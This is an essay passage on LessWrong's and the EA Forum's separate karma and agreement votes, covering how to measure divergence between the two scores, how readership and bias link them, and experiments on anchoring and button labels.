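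Another member replied that it depends on what the author expected. If nearly everyone is likely to agree, a vote to disagree is more informative because it is more surprising. Both points are right, because a vote that the author expected with probability *p* conveys log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. If there are five colors and the author thinks a voter is equally likely to favor any of them, a vote to agree conveys log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits and a vote to disagree conveys log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.3. If the author was instead 90% sure that the voter favored blue, a vote to agree conveys about 0.15 bits and a vote to disagree about 3.3.

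But in both cases, an author who gets an "agree" knows which color the voter favors, while one who gets a "disagree" is left with four possible colors, or 2 bits of uncertainty if the four are equally likely. An author surprised by a "disagree" learns that they misjudged the voter, but not what the voter believes.

People who disagree with a claim about alignment can hold very different views. The first CaML poll included the claim that robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Brazilek explained that "disagree" was meant to cover both people who think later training is enough and people who think the field needs an entirely new approach. The first group is fairly optimistic about current methods, while the second thinks they will fail. A model that learned from the votes alone would treat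 the two groups as holding the same view.

Some votes to disagree may not express disagreement. At the launch, one reader predicted that many people would vote to move the agreement score towards what they thought a comment deserved, as some members had always done with karma. A reader who mildly agrees with a claim might then vote against it because a score of +40 seems too high. Another member said he tended to downvote statements he expected others to support, and either ignored obviously wrong ones or replied to them. If people use the agreement vote this way, popular claims will get more disagree votes than unpopular claims that the same people consider worse.

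The obvious remedy is to ask voters for their reasons. Maria, in *Lauren Maria's Shortform*, complained that the button lets people disagree without having to say why, and a LessWrong member worried that clicking it would satisfy an urge that might otherwise lead to a careful reply. The EA Forum's polls invite people to explain themselves as soon as they have voted. According to Tremlett (2025), in *Using the EA Forum's Poll Feature*, this has been surprisingly effective at getting them to comment. Neither forum's ordinary agreement vote requires an explanation, so most voters' reasons never reach the author.

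### Should agreement affect ranking?

A reader who has time for only three comments on a technical post and can't check the arguments has good reason to want the three that informed people think are correct. A persuasive comment with a hidden mistake could leave them worse off than reading nothing. On this view, LessWrong was wrong to remove agreement from the ranking, because whether a comment is correct is one of the most important things about it.

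The critic at the launch voted on this principle when he multiplied how glad he was that a comment existed by how much he agreed with it. An EA Forum member went further and questioned whether the two judgments differ meaningfully. He asked why anyone would appreciate a critical post they thought was wrong, or want others to spend time on it. He argued that encouraging people to upvote unpopular views could place bad arguments above good ones.

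A reader on LessWrong answered that a comment can make a true claim without being "truth-tracking", that is, without helping people find out what is true. The commenter in the running example links to experiments and names a result that would change her mind. These habits help the discussion even if she is wrong, because they make it easier for someone to show that she is. A thread where voters reward them is less likely to become an echo chamber than one where voters reward what they already believe. An EA Forum member similarly argued that a community stays healthier if its members mostly encounter arguments they haven't heard, and spend less time learning what other people think in order to defer to them.

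Suppose a reader rates the dissenting comment 8 out of 10 for how glad he is to see it, and gives it a 25% chance of being right. He rates a short restatement of the majority view 3 out of 10 and gives it a 90% chance. Multiplying the two numbers puts the restatement first, by 2.7 to 2. That may suit a newcomer who wants to know the standard answer. But the 25% is the opinion the dissenter is trying to change. If it is too low, using it to rank her comment makes the mistake harder to discover, because fewer people see her argument.

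The reply assumes that voters can recognise a good contribution without first deciding whether it is right. The critic said he couldn't. He saw no clean distinction between "truth-tracking" and "true", and he felt confused every time he voted.

One member responded to the proposal for a slider that post authors could set by suggesting a compromise in which agreement would change the order of comments within a thread but not affect karma. Visitors to a thread with a factual question would then see the most accepted answer first, but nobody would gain standing or a heavier vote just for holding popular views. Whether even this is worth doing depends on who casts the agreement votes. A member's vote weight comes from karma earned on any subject, so someone who is popular for essays on psychology can outvote a specialist on a question about how models are trained.

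## How often the karma and agreement scores diverge

Leaving agreement out of the ranking matters only if the two scores would order comments differently. During the launch discussion, one LessWrong reader said they would be "extremely surprised" if karma did not track agreement in most cases. They expected the scores to diverge only for a narrow range of comments: excellent statements of arguments people disagree with, true but banal remarks, "actual voting" (presumably comments that serve as options in a poll), and comments on posts with a lot of social conflict. The reader offered to bet on this if someone could make the claim precise.

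### Three ways to measure divergence

One way to make the claim precise is to use the correlation between the two scores. If comment *i* has karma score *Kᵢ* and agreement score *Aᵢ*, and *K̄* and *Ā* are the averages over all comments, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*Kᵢ* − *K̄*)(*Aᵢ* − *Ā*) / √[Σ(*Kᵢ* − *K̄*)² × Σ(*Aᵢ* − *Ā*)²].

The correlation between karma and agreement scores is 1 if they rise together along a straight line, −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship.

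Another option is to calculate the share of comments whose karma and agreement scores have opposite signs. A third is to rank a thread's comments once by karma and once by agreement, then average the distance between each comment's two positions. This average is the thread's mean rank gap.

The three measures can give completely different answers, as these invented threads of three comments show.

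| Thread | Karma scores | Agreement scores | Correlation | Opposite signs | Mean rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 20, 10 | −5, −15, −25 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| B | 30, 20, 10 | 10, 20, 30 | −1 | 0 of 3 | 1.33 |
| C | 100, 3, 2 | 90, −2, 1 | 0.999 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |

In thread A, voters upvoted every comment but disagreed with all of them. Two-axis voting was designed to make this visible, but the correlation is perfect and the rank gap is zero, because both measures only compare comments with one another. In thread B, voters agreed with all three comments but gave the most karma to the one they agreed with least. Counting comments whose karma and agreement scores have opposite signs would miss this divergence. In thread C, one very popular comment almost entirely determines the correlation, so the other two could have almost any small scores without changing it much.

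Counting how often the two scores have opposite signs also ignores their size. A comment with +30 karma and −1 agreement counts as divergent, while one with +30 and +1 does not, though a single vote could turn one into the other. The EA Forum comment about Jeff Bezos's climate money had two positive scores, but it divided voters on karma (9 points from 11 votes) as well as on agreement.

The result also depends on which comments the researcher includes. *Talking to the crowd* (2015), a study of discussions on Reddit, found that slightly more than half of all comments had exactly one point, which came from the comment's own author, and only 5% had less than one. A comment with no votes from readers gives no evidence about whether readers separate the two judgments. If half of 1,000 comments have no votes from readers and 50 have scores with opposite signs, those 50 are 5% of all comments but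 10% of those with reader votes. If negative karma is as rare on LessWrong, nearly all the comments with opposite signs will have positive karma and negative agreement.

A rank gap is less sensitive to one huge score, but it can make trivial differences look important. If three comments have karma scores of 51, 50 and 49 and agreement scores of 49, 50 and 51, their mean rank gap is the largest possible for three comments. A gap of three places is also a much bigger difference among five comments than among a hundred, so anyone comparing threads should divide each thread's gap by the largest possible for its size.

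An EA Forum user who wanted to find comments that people appreciate but disagree with suggested another measure, which was to sort the whole forum by the negative product of the two scores, −*K* × *A*. This finds large divergences but heavily favours busy threads. If voters give a comment an average of +1 for karma and −1 for agreement, the product is 25 with five voters and 2,500 with fifty. The product is also the same for a comment with −20 karma and +20 agreement as for one with the signs reversed, so the search would have to exclude comments with negative karma.

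### The EA Forum's outliers in 2022

In the first months of agreement voting on the EA Forum, one member was shown a comment with strong agreement but heavily negative karma, and looked for others like it. The member compared the two scores across the forum's comments, though there were not yet many to analyse, and found a strong relationship between them, which the member called unsurprising.

The member also identified roughly four types of outlier. The comment that had prompted the search turned out to be the best example of its type. The member had hoped that one group would be "so bad it's good", but was disappointed and advised readers against clicking on those comments. The member also gave an honourable mention to a comment whose author saw no point in the agreement vote, and which enough people had disagreed with to make it a curiosity.

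Most of the extreme comments came from posts about heated controversies. A reader noticed that the comments with the highest agreement scores were all defences against questioning or criticism, mostly of the movement's leaders or their actions, and none was about the movement's core work. Another reader pointed out that long-standing members' votes count for more and that these members may be more likely to defend the movement, so a high agreement score doesn't necessarily mean that more people agreed.

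These results fit the launch prediction fairly well. The scores usually moved together, and the exceptions included posts with a lot of social conflict. But the member was looking for the most extreme scores, which only comments with many votes can get, and controversies attract voters. In 2022, all ten of the EA Forum's highest-karma posts were about the community itself, although such posts received less than a third of the forum's total karma. A search for extremes would therefore turn up controversies even if moderate divergence were just as common in technical threads. Finding out whether the range of exceptions is narrow would require looking at ordinary comments too.

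A comment with much more karma than agreement may be controversial, or many of its voters may have cast only a karma vote. One reader also wanted to see the ratio of the two scores, because a comment on the list had three times as much karma as agreement and so seemed controversial. The ratio would be the same if two thirds of the voters cast only a karma vote and the rest all agreed.

### How readership links the two scores

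One reader of the EA Forum analysis suggested that the two scores are strongly related because people are biased towards comments they agree with, and because true comments tend to be both more useful and more widely accepted. Another thought the main reason was simply that some comments have many more readers than others. The first reader replied that this could probably be broken down into the other two explanations.

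A small calculation shows that it can't, at least not entirely. Let *N* be the number of people who vote on a comment, *x* their average karma vote and *y* their average agreement vote. For simplicity, suppose everyone who votes casts both votes. Then

*K* = *Nx* and *A* = *Ny*.

Suppose also that *N*, *x* and *y* are independent, so that how much voters liked a comment does not predict how much they agreed with it. Let *N* have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 20, so that some comments get a handful of votes and others get dozens. Let *x* and *y* each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

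The average of a squared quantity equals its mean squared plus its standard deviation squared. Writing E for an average over comments, this gives

E[*N*²] = 20² + 20² = 800 and E[*x*²] = E[*y*²] = 1² + 1² = 2.

The covariance, which measures how far the two scores vary together, is

Cov(*K*, *A*) = E[*N*²] E[*x*] E[*y*] − (E[*N*] E[*x*]) (E[*N*] E[*y*]) = 800 − 400 = 400.

The variance of the karma score is

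Var(*K*) = E[*N*²] E[*x*²] − (E[*N*] E[*x*])² = 1,600 − 400 = 1,200,

and the agreement score has the same variance. The correlation is therefore

*r* = 400 / √(1,200 × 1,200) = 1/3 ≈ 0.33.

The two scores correlate at 0.33 even though the judgments behind them are unrelated. A mean of 5 voters with a standard deviation of 5 gives the same correlation, because it depends on how unevenly readers are spread across comments rather than on the mean itself. With a standard deviation of 40 instead of 20, the correlation rises to 0.44. *Talking to the crowd* found that positive karma on Reddit was very uneven, with a few comments getting enormous totals and most getting little or none. The correlation also rises if comments differ less in how voters receive them. With the original readership but a standard deviation of 0.5 for *x* and *y*, it is 0.67.

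The effect depends on most votes being positive. If the average agreement vote across all comments were zero, extra readers would push some scores up and others down, so readership alone would create no correlation. On the EA Forum, though, most people who vote on posts upvote them, so more voters usually means more karma. The reader who wanted to break the explanation down was right that something has to make people vote positively. But people can tend to vote positively on both scales without preferring the comments they agree with.

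The same model shows what to make of an observed correlation. If *ρ* is the correlation between the average votes *x* and *y*, the correlation between the total scores becomes

*r* = 1/3 + (2/3)*ρ*.

An observed correlation of 0.8 would then correspond to *ρ* = 0.7, which is still strong. An observed correlation of zero would correspond to *ρ* = −0.5, meaning voters tended to give more karma to comments they agreed with less. These conversions hold only for the invented figures above, but the observed correlation will be shifted upward in the same way on any site with uneven readership and mostly positive votes.

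Karma and agreement scores can correlate positively across pooled threads even when the comment with more karma has less agreement in every thread. Suppose four people vote on each comment in a quiet thread and forty on each comment in a busy one. In both threads, the more valued comment gets an average karma vote of 1.5 and an average agreement vote of 1, while the other comment gets 1 for karma and 1.5 for agreement.

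| Comment | Voters | Karma score | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet thread, more valued | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Quiet thread, more agreed with | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Busy thread, more valued | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Busy thread, more agreed with | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Within each thread, the comment with more karma has less agreement, but across all four comments the correlation between the two scores is 0.82. A researcher who calculated one correlation for the whole site would conclude that comments with more karma nearly always have more agreement.

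One way to reduce this problem is to remove the author's automatic upvote and then divide each score by the number of people who cast that kind of vote. In the example, this gives 1.5 and 1 for the more valued comment in both threads, however busy they are. The averages are unreliable when only two or three people have voted. They also still include vote weight, so a comment that attracts votes from long-standing members can have high averages on both axes.

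The other is to compare comments only within a thread. This removes most of the difference in readership between popular and obscure posts, but some comments in a thread are still read more than others. Early comments have more time to collect votes, and comments with more karma appear higher up, where more people see them and can cast either vote. Comparing top-level comments posted at about the same time is therefore better than comparing one of them with a reply five levels down.

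### Both scores in one alignment thread

Nobody appears to have published a rate of divergence for alignment discussions, but a single thread can show how the two scores behave on real votes. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) defends the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of building AI much more capable than people. These were the first five top-level comments about a week after it was posted, with the thread sorted by score.

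| Comment | Karma | Agreement | Rank by karma | Rank by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raemon quotes Soares: people who see the danger should say that AI development ought to stop | 46 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| Neel Nanda rejects the book's thesis but thinks its authors acted reasonably | 44 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Ryan Greenblatt argues that the book makes a broader claim than Raemon says | 41 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
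| Vladimir Nesov objects to Raemon's request that readers not distance themselves from the book over small disagreements | 19 | 19 | 4 | 2 |
| Greenblatt criticises the authors' case that AI would kill literally everyone | 18 | −7 | 5 | 5 |

Four of the five comments have positive karma and positive agreement. The other, Greenblatt's last comment, has positive karma and negative agreement, but it ranks fifth by both scores, so its rank gap is zero despite the opposite signs. Across all five comments, the correlation between the two scores is 0.49 and the mean rank gap is 0.8. Nesov's comment has equal karma and agreement scores but ranks two places higher by agreement, because voters gave the comments by Nanda and Greenblatt a lot of karma and much less agreement.

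Nineteen of the replies beneath these comments also had at least 10 karma. (LessWrong folded the replies with less than that and showed only their karma score.) With the replies included, the count is:

| | Positive agreement | Zero agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive karma** | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| **Negative karma** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation across these 24 comments is 0.93, but much of it comes from two replies by Soares, one with 139 karma and 75 agreement and the other with 111 karma and 79 agreement. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.65, so the comments support the launch prediction less strongly than the 0.93 suggests. Thread C in the invented examples had the same problem in a more extreme form.

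A few votes could also change the count of opposite signs. Five of the 20 comments with positive karma and agreement scores had an agreement score of 1. If each had received one more normal disagree vote from a member with at least 1,000 karma, its agreement score would have fallen to −1, and the number of divergent comments would have risen from three to eight. A reply with 27 karma and 1 agreement is arguably a better example than one with 12 karma and −6 agreement of readers valuing a comment without collectively accepting it, but only the second has opposite signs.

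Greenblatt wrote all three comments with negative agreement, each about whether an AI that seized power would kill every human. He thought it fairly likely that some people would survive, though he expected a takeover to kill most people and considered it a terrible outcome. Voters may have rejected the same claim three times, which for a statistical estimate is closer to one observation than to three. A thread without this dispute might have had no comments whose karma and agreement scores had opposite signs.

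The bottom row, for comments with negative karma, is empty because all 126 comments in the thread had at least 1 karma. The 24 comments are also among the higher-karma ones in the thread, where only 44 had 10 karma or more. Readers may vote differently on obscure comments, and on technical threads than on an argument about a much-publicised book. The share of alignment comments whose scores diverge remains unmeasured, and it can't be estimated from these figures.

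### Data that would settle it

Researchers have published large collections of LessWrong comments, but these lack the agreement scores needed to compare the two votes. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* compared styles of argument on Reddit and LessWrong using 708,807 LessWrong replies. It appeared in May 2022, a month before the agreement vote became standard. A crawl from May 2026 contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. Its records include each comment's karma score, number of votes, time of posting and place in the thread, but its published list of fields has no agreement score. The crawl also leaves out quick takes.

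The 2026 crawl used LessWrong's public interface, through which programs can request data about posts and comments. The missing agreement figures are evidently available to other software, since GreaterWrong can display them. According to a tutorial on the interface, users can't sort results by an arbitrary combination of fields, so a researcher would have to download the comments and calculate the divergence afterwards. A reader of the tutorial asked how to find comments with negative agreement and positive karma, which is most of what a study of the divergence would need.

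The researcher should choose alignment threads by topic and date before looking at any scores, using only threads that began after 24 June 2022. Otherwise it would be easy to pick memorable arguments, which are often memorable because voters were divided. Waiting until most of the voting is over would also help. *Talking to the crowd*, a study of Reddit, collected comments at least 48 hours after the post went up. Scores can still change later, particularly if somebody draws attention to the comments. The EA Forum member who searched for outliers recorded their scores at the time, because publishing the list might send new voters to those comments.

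A researcher would need both scores for each comment and the number of votes behind each score. They could then remove the author's automatic upvote, exclude comments with too few votes, and report how many they excluded. A table of the four combinations of positive and negative scores should list zeros separately, since a zero can result from evenly split votes. The average score per vote, and the gap between a comment's karma and agreement ranks within its thread, would show divergences that the signs alone do not.

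Any margin of error should account for the fact that comments in the same thread are related. A simple method is to draw a random sample of whole threads from the collection, with repeats allowed, recalculate the result, and do this many times. If the result changes a lot depending on whether one or two heated threads are in the sample, the collection is weak evidence about a typical alignment discussion, even if it contains thousands of comments.

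These calculations could settle half of the proposed bet, which is whether karma tracks agreement in most cases. The other half was that the exceptions would be of a few particular kinds: excellent arguments for unpopular conclusions, banal truths, and comments that came from social conflicts. To check that, someone would have to read the divergent comments and decide which of these kinds, if any, each one belongs to. They should do so without seeing the scores, and with ordinary comments mixed in, or they might call an argument excellent because it had a lot of karma.

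## Whether voters keep the two judgments apart

Busy threads raise both scores, but the link between karma and agreement probably has other causes too. The EA Forum reader who doubted that readership was the main cause suggested two others. One is that voters are biased in favour of comments they agree with. The other is that true claims tend to be useful as well as win agreement, which would link the scores even if everyone voted fairly. The reader suspected that voting on the forum was closer to fair than to biased, but didn't assume it.

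Karma can still be a good measure of quality if it rises with agreement because true comments tend to earn both kinds of vote. But if the cause is voters' bias toward conclusions they already accept, karma partly reflects those prior views, and the separate agreement vote has not fixed the problem it was meant to fix.

### Why the correlation fits both explanations

In this invented example, 100 readers each cast a one-point vote on each of two comments, one making a true claim and one a false claim. On the biased forum, readers upvote whatever they agree with and downvote everything else. On the fair forum, readers who agree with a comment are no more likely to upvote it than readers who disagree.

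| Comment | Readers | Upvotes on the biased forum | Upvotes on the fair forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | 80 who agree | 80 | 64 |
| True claim | 20 who disagree | 0 | 16 |
| False claim | 20 who agree | 20 | 4 |
| False claim | 80 who disagree | 0 | 16 |

Everyone votes either up or down. On both forums, the true claim ends with +60 karma and +60 agreement, and the false claim ends with −60 for each score, so no one could tell the forums apart using the scores alone.

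LessWrong's team could do better, because the site's database links each vote to a voter. But real ballots would still be hard to interpret, because a good argument can change a reader's mind. A doubtful reader who finds a comment convincing can honestly upvote it and mark agreement, and a reader who finds a fatal error can honestly downvote it and mark disagreement. Both ballots would look like ones from the biased forum.

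Researchers can avoid this by asking people what they think before they read. Let *t* be how strongly a reader accepted the conclusion beforehand, and *q* the rating the argument would get from a reader with no opinion. The reader's rating is then roughly

*R* = *q* + *bt*,

where *b* measures the bias. The bias explanation predicts that *b* is well above zero, so the same argument gets a better rating from people who already believed its conclusion. The truth explanation predicts that *b* is close to zero and that *q* is usually higher for true claims. The two also differ on forecasts that later succeed or fail. If voters are biased, popular forecasts that turned out wrong should still have earned high karma at the time.

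A positive *b* is sometimes justified. A mathematician who reads a proof that 1 = 2 is right to assume it contains a mistake before finding it. But on a disputed question about alignment, readers on both sides can reason this way, and a vote based on such reasoning is better evidence of what the reader already believed than of the argument's quality.

### How prior opinions affect ratings of arguments

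The bias explanation is a case of the halo effect, in which a rater's judgment of one trait influences their ratings of others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that officers who rated a soldier highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on others. On a forum, a reader's opinion of the conclusion would influence how they rate the contribution.

In the classic 1979 experiment on arguments, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each group found the study that favoured its own side more convincing. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods for some participants, so a real difference in method could not explain the result.

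*A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* defines bias as the effect of a person's attitude on how persuasive they find a given argument, which matches *b* in the equation. The study used three arguments for a position and three against it, ranging from mild to extreme. The researchers expected attitudes to matter most for the extreme arguments and reported an asymmetry between the ratings of arguments for and against. If the same is true of LessWrong, readers' opinions may distort votes on arguments for one side of a dispute more than votes on arguments for the other.

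Research on myside bias, the habit of favouring one's own side when producing or judging arguments, gives little reason to expect LessWrong's members to separate quality from agreement better than most people do, even though many of them joined to learn to reason better. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reviews studies of people who are disposed to consider evidence against their own views. These people show less of most cognitive biases, but about as much myside bias as everyone else. One of the studies found no significant correlation between either of two measures of myside bias and either of two thinking dispositions.

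*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* found slightly more myside bias in open-minded thinkers, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. That association largely disappeared when they controlled for political affiliation (*r* = 0.05). With that control, people with more intellectual humility showed somewhat less of the bias (*r* = −0.17), so character may matter a little. None of this research measured forum votes, but it is a reason not to assume that a community that values fairness will be fair.

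### What happens when a button gets a different label

LessWrong's second vote is based on the idea that people will judge quality and agreement separately if they have a button for each. In *Like, Recommend, or Respect*, Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco (2017) tested a simpler version of this idea by changing only the word on a single button. Their earlier report, the Center for Media Engagement's *Engagement Buttons*, contains the detailed figures.

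The researchers asked 780 American adults for their views on either gay rights or right-to-work laws, which let employees keep a job without paying union dues. Each participant then read a news article on that subject with eight comments under it, four leaning left and four leaning right. A third saw a "Like" button beside each comment, a third saw "Recommend" and a third saw "Respect". The researchers recorded the clicks without drawing attention to this.

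People mostly clicked on comments they agreed with, whatever the label. For the right-leaning comments, the report also shows how strongly people's attitudes predicted their clicks. Each coefficient below is the figure for "Like" plus the report's estimated effect of the label. The further a coefficient is from zero, the more strongly attitudes predicted clicks.

| Comments | Like | Recommend | Respect |
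|---|---|---|---|
| For right-to-work laws | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Against gay rights | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

The second row is negative because the attitude scale measured support for gay rights, and supporters clicked less on comments against them. With the "Respect" button, people's opinions made almost no difference to how much they clicked on those comments. For the comments in favour of right-to-work laws, "Respect" cut the effect of opinion by about two thirds compared with "Like". That reduction is estimated at 0.47 with a standard error of 0.20, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.86. The evidence is weaker that "Respect" differs from "Like" on the comments against gay rights, and that "Recommend" differs from "Like" on the right-to-work comments.

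The results were different for left-leaning comments. The label made no difference to clicks on comments against right-to-work laws. On comments in favour of gay rights, people clicked an average of 1.02 times with "Like", 1.13 with "Recommend" and 1.69 with "Respect", regardless of their own views. "Respect" increased clicks on these comments but didn't make people any less partisan.

So a label can weaken the effect of opinion, but not reliably, and in the right-to-work case some of the effect remained. Each participant also had only one button, so the experiment can't show whether readers stop using the main button to disagree when they have a separate way to do so, which is the claim behind two-axis voting. And participants couldn't downvote, while much of the worry on LessWrong is about readers downvoting dissent.

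The name of the karma vote may encourage voters to mix the two judgments. LessWrong's team introduced it as the "overall" vote, and one user admitted to counting agreement towards it because the word almost implied that they should. The user suggested "important" instead. A reply pointed out that "overall" was explicitly supposed to mean overall. The user had assumed that the main vote excluded agreement and was surprised that the launch announcement mostly supported the reply. Some of the correlation may therefore come from people following the instructions.

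### How members describe their own voting

In the same discussion, one of the site's developers said that agreement voting had not kept groupthink out of karma votes, though it had helped a bit to separate the two. He thought people naturally react to a comment first with an overall judgment, which includes whether they agree with it, approve of it and got something out of it. He said it was still most natural for people to strong-upvote whatever they felt a tribal pull towards. He considered asking strong upvoters to tick a reason, such as that they agreed with the comment, had learned something from it, or thought others had undervalued it.

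Others were more positive. One reader, who came mainly for AI safety, was frustrated that people didn't always vote first on a comment's value and effort and then separately on agreement, but was pleased that the feature worked as well as it did. Lindquist, who had built apps with social features, would never have guessed that two separate votes could work, and thought they could work only on LessWrong.

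These accounts come from a few volunteers, who may misjudge themselves. *Bias in bias recognition* found that people see others, but not themselves, as biased by their existing beliefs, so a member who says he keeps the two judgments apart may not notice when he mixes them. The user who admitted to mixing them is more believable, because people seldom report a bias they don't have, but that admission doesn't show how common the habit is.

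### Scores that readers see before the comment

Readers can also be influenced by earlier votes, because LessWrong shows them a comment's author, karma score and agreement score before its text. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, written after the site introduced reacts in 2023, that this makes it harder for readers to form their own opinion and makes karma a worse guide to a comment's value. He was worried about anchoring, in which seeing a score sways the next reader's judgment.

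His main evidence was a 2013 experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, reported in *Social influence bias*. They worked with a news site where users voted on comments, much as they do on Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. They needed to randomize to separate influence from quality because, as Taylor (2013) explained in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a comment with a high score may later get more upvotes simply because it is good.

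The first person to see a comment after it received an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than if it had been left alone. This increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 readers would normally have upvoted, about 13 did. The artificially upvoted comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. An artificial downvote led to more downvotes, but also to more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it, and the two effects cancelled out in the long run. Taylor and his colleagues found little sign that the artificial votes had attracted more positive voters. The same kinds of people voted differently, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

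According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Matthew Jackson, an economist who was not involved in the study, wondered whether the herding depended on how subjective or emotional a topic was. If so, claims about future AI systems that nobody can test yet might be more prone to herding than reports of an experiment.

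Turner thought the effect might be larger on LessWrong, where an early upvote also brings a comment more readers. The site in the experiment didn't make highly rated comments more visible. He added that a displayed agreement score of +25 may influence people more than a single vote. Yet two people who replied said high scores made them look harder for flaws. One expected more karma for finding a serious mistake in a popular comment. The other put more effort into writing up an objection when a popular comment was misleading more people.

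One small test comes from LessWrong itself. In 2012, the writer Gwern used a second account to comment on new posts, both his own and those of other authors who had agreed to take part (*LW anchoring experiment*). Each comment began with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", chosen by coin flip, and then gave a stock reason such as "not enough math". Gwern cast no votes with these comments, although Turner described the experiment as one with random votes. After a month, Gwern recorded each post's karma.

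The eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. Much of this gap came from one post with 120 karma. Without it, the positive group averaged 33, and its median was only 22, compared with 19 for the negative group. A rank-based test gave *p* = 0.11 with that post and *p* = 0.20 without it, so chance could easily have produced the difference. When Gwern replaced the post's karma with its group's average, he estimated an effect of about 12 points, with a plausible range of −7 to 32.

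He still thought the result was some evidence for anchoring, because with 17 posts only an enormous effect would have been significant. Voters downvoted the negative comments to about −6 on average, and the site hid heavily downvoted comments, so many later readers may never have seen them. The test also came ten years before the agreement vote, and it changed what a commenter wrote rather than the displayed score.

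Neither experiment shows that anchoring makes karma and agreement move together. That would require one score to affect votes on the other, as when seeing high karma makes a reader more willing to agree. Muchnik and colleagues studied a site with a single score, so they couldn't observe this. Turner came to think that high karma probably makes people think a comment is good more than it makes them agree with it.

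The author's name could link the two votes more directly, since a reader who admires someone may be inclined both to upvote and to agree. Superinteressante's *Como a identidade online molda nosso uso da redes* describes an 89-week experiment on a Reddit-like site, with about 350,000 comments and more than 6,400 viewers. Viewers saw some comments with the commenter's name and others without it. Names accounted for up to 61% of the variation in voting, and being identified helped commenters with good reputations and hurt those with bad ones. LessWrong shows usernames by default, though members can hide them in their settings.

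### Turner's proposals and Habryka's replies

Turner thought the biggest improvement would be to hide both scores for the first hour after somebody posts a comment, so that one lucky strong upvote could not start a cascade. He also wanted to put the username and both scores below the text, and to hide reacts until the reader reached the end.

Habryka replied that readers need scores to decide what to read. He reads perhaps a tenth of what he scrolls past, and it makes a huge difference to him whether a comment is at +2 or +35. Turner answered that people could glance at the bottom of a comment first. Habryka thought this was too slow for long comments, though LessWrong's front-page feed already puts the votes at the bottom and shortens comments so the end is always in view.

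Turner then suggested keeping the karma score at the top, without buttons, and putting the agreement score and both sets of buttons at the bottom. Readers could still use karma to choose what to read, but they would read the argument before seeing how many people agreed with it. Someone who evidently helps to design the site had tried showing karma in both places and found it disorienting, especially for new users. They also wanted to keep the two scores side by side so that newcomers would learn that LessWrong treats approval and agreement as different things.

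One participant had a different objection to the plan to hide scores for an hour. When a comment had lost points because it accidentally upset somebody, he regularly gave it a strong upvote that he wouldn't otherwise have given, and he often took the vote back once other people had upvoted the comment. He needed to see the score to do this. His habit resembles the correction that Muchnik and colleagues found after artificial downvotes, and it means that some strong upvotes on LessWrong depend on the current score as well as on the comment. In the end he was inclined to accept the delay for comments on posts, but not for quick takes or posts, where early downvotes do more harm.

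Another user asked why the team didn't run an A/B test, in which a site shows different versions to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. Habryka answered that he had spent hundreds of hours trying to make such tests work and had basically never learned anything useful from them. He said the same was true of most people he knew in product design.

### Two tests that could decide

One test, which needs no new software, is to compare the karma of dissenting comments before and after LessWrong added the agreement vote in June 2022. If readers had been using their single vote to express disagreement, some should have moved that disagreement to the new vote, and dissenting comments should have gained karma. If they had mostly been voting on quality, the karma of those comments should have changed little.

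The EA Forum would be a useful comparison, because it kept the single vote until September 2022. Suppose that on LessWrong the average dissenting comment scored higher than 40% of the comments in its thread before the change and 52% in the following two months. If the figures on the EA Forum over the same period were 42% and 45%, the estimated effect would be

(52 − 40) − (45 − 42) = 9 percentage points.

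A comment's karma rank within its thread is a better measure than its raw karma, since total votes can grow as a site gains members. The short window also ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which could have brought in new readers. People who can't see the scores would have to decide which comments dissent, preferably on questions where a survey shows what most members believed. They should also rate the comments' reasoning, since the new system may have encouraged better dissenters to write.

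A clear gain would show that people had been voting by agreement before the change, but not that they had stopped. No gain would be harder to interpret, because voters might have been fair all along or equally biased before and after.

The other test is to randomly assign readers to see both scores, only karma, only agreement or neither. If people who can see a high agreement score give more karma than people who can't, then seeing the agreement score is part of why the two scores correlate. As a variation, one commenter on Turner's post suggested adding random noise to the displayed scores and checking whether each person's votes follow it. This would measure anchoring precisely, but the site would have to show readers false scores.

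The test would need a large but reasonable number of readers. If 5% of readers normally upvote a comment and a visible score raises this by the 32% that Muchnik and colleagues found, to 6.6%, a test would need about 3,300 views in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect half as large would take nearly four times as many. A real test would need more views than these figures suggest, because votes by the same person or on the same comment aren't independent.

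Hiding scores would isolate the effect of anchoring, but readers would still bring their own opinions to the argument. To measure that bias, the site could ask readers for their view of a claim before they opened the comments, perhaps with the kind of poll the EA Forum already has, and then hide the scores while they voted. Any link between their earlier opinions and their karma votes could not then come from seeing the scores or from the argument changing their minds.

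Nobody in the discussion of Turner's post reported having run either test, and whether anyone has done so elsewhere is not established.

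## Using the two scores as labels of argument quality

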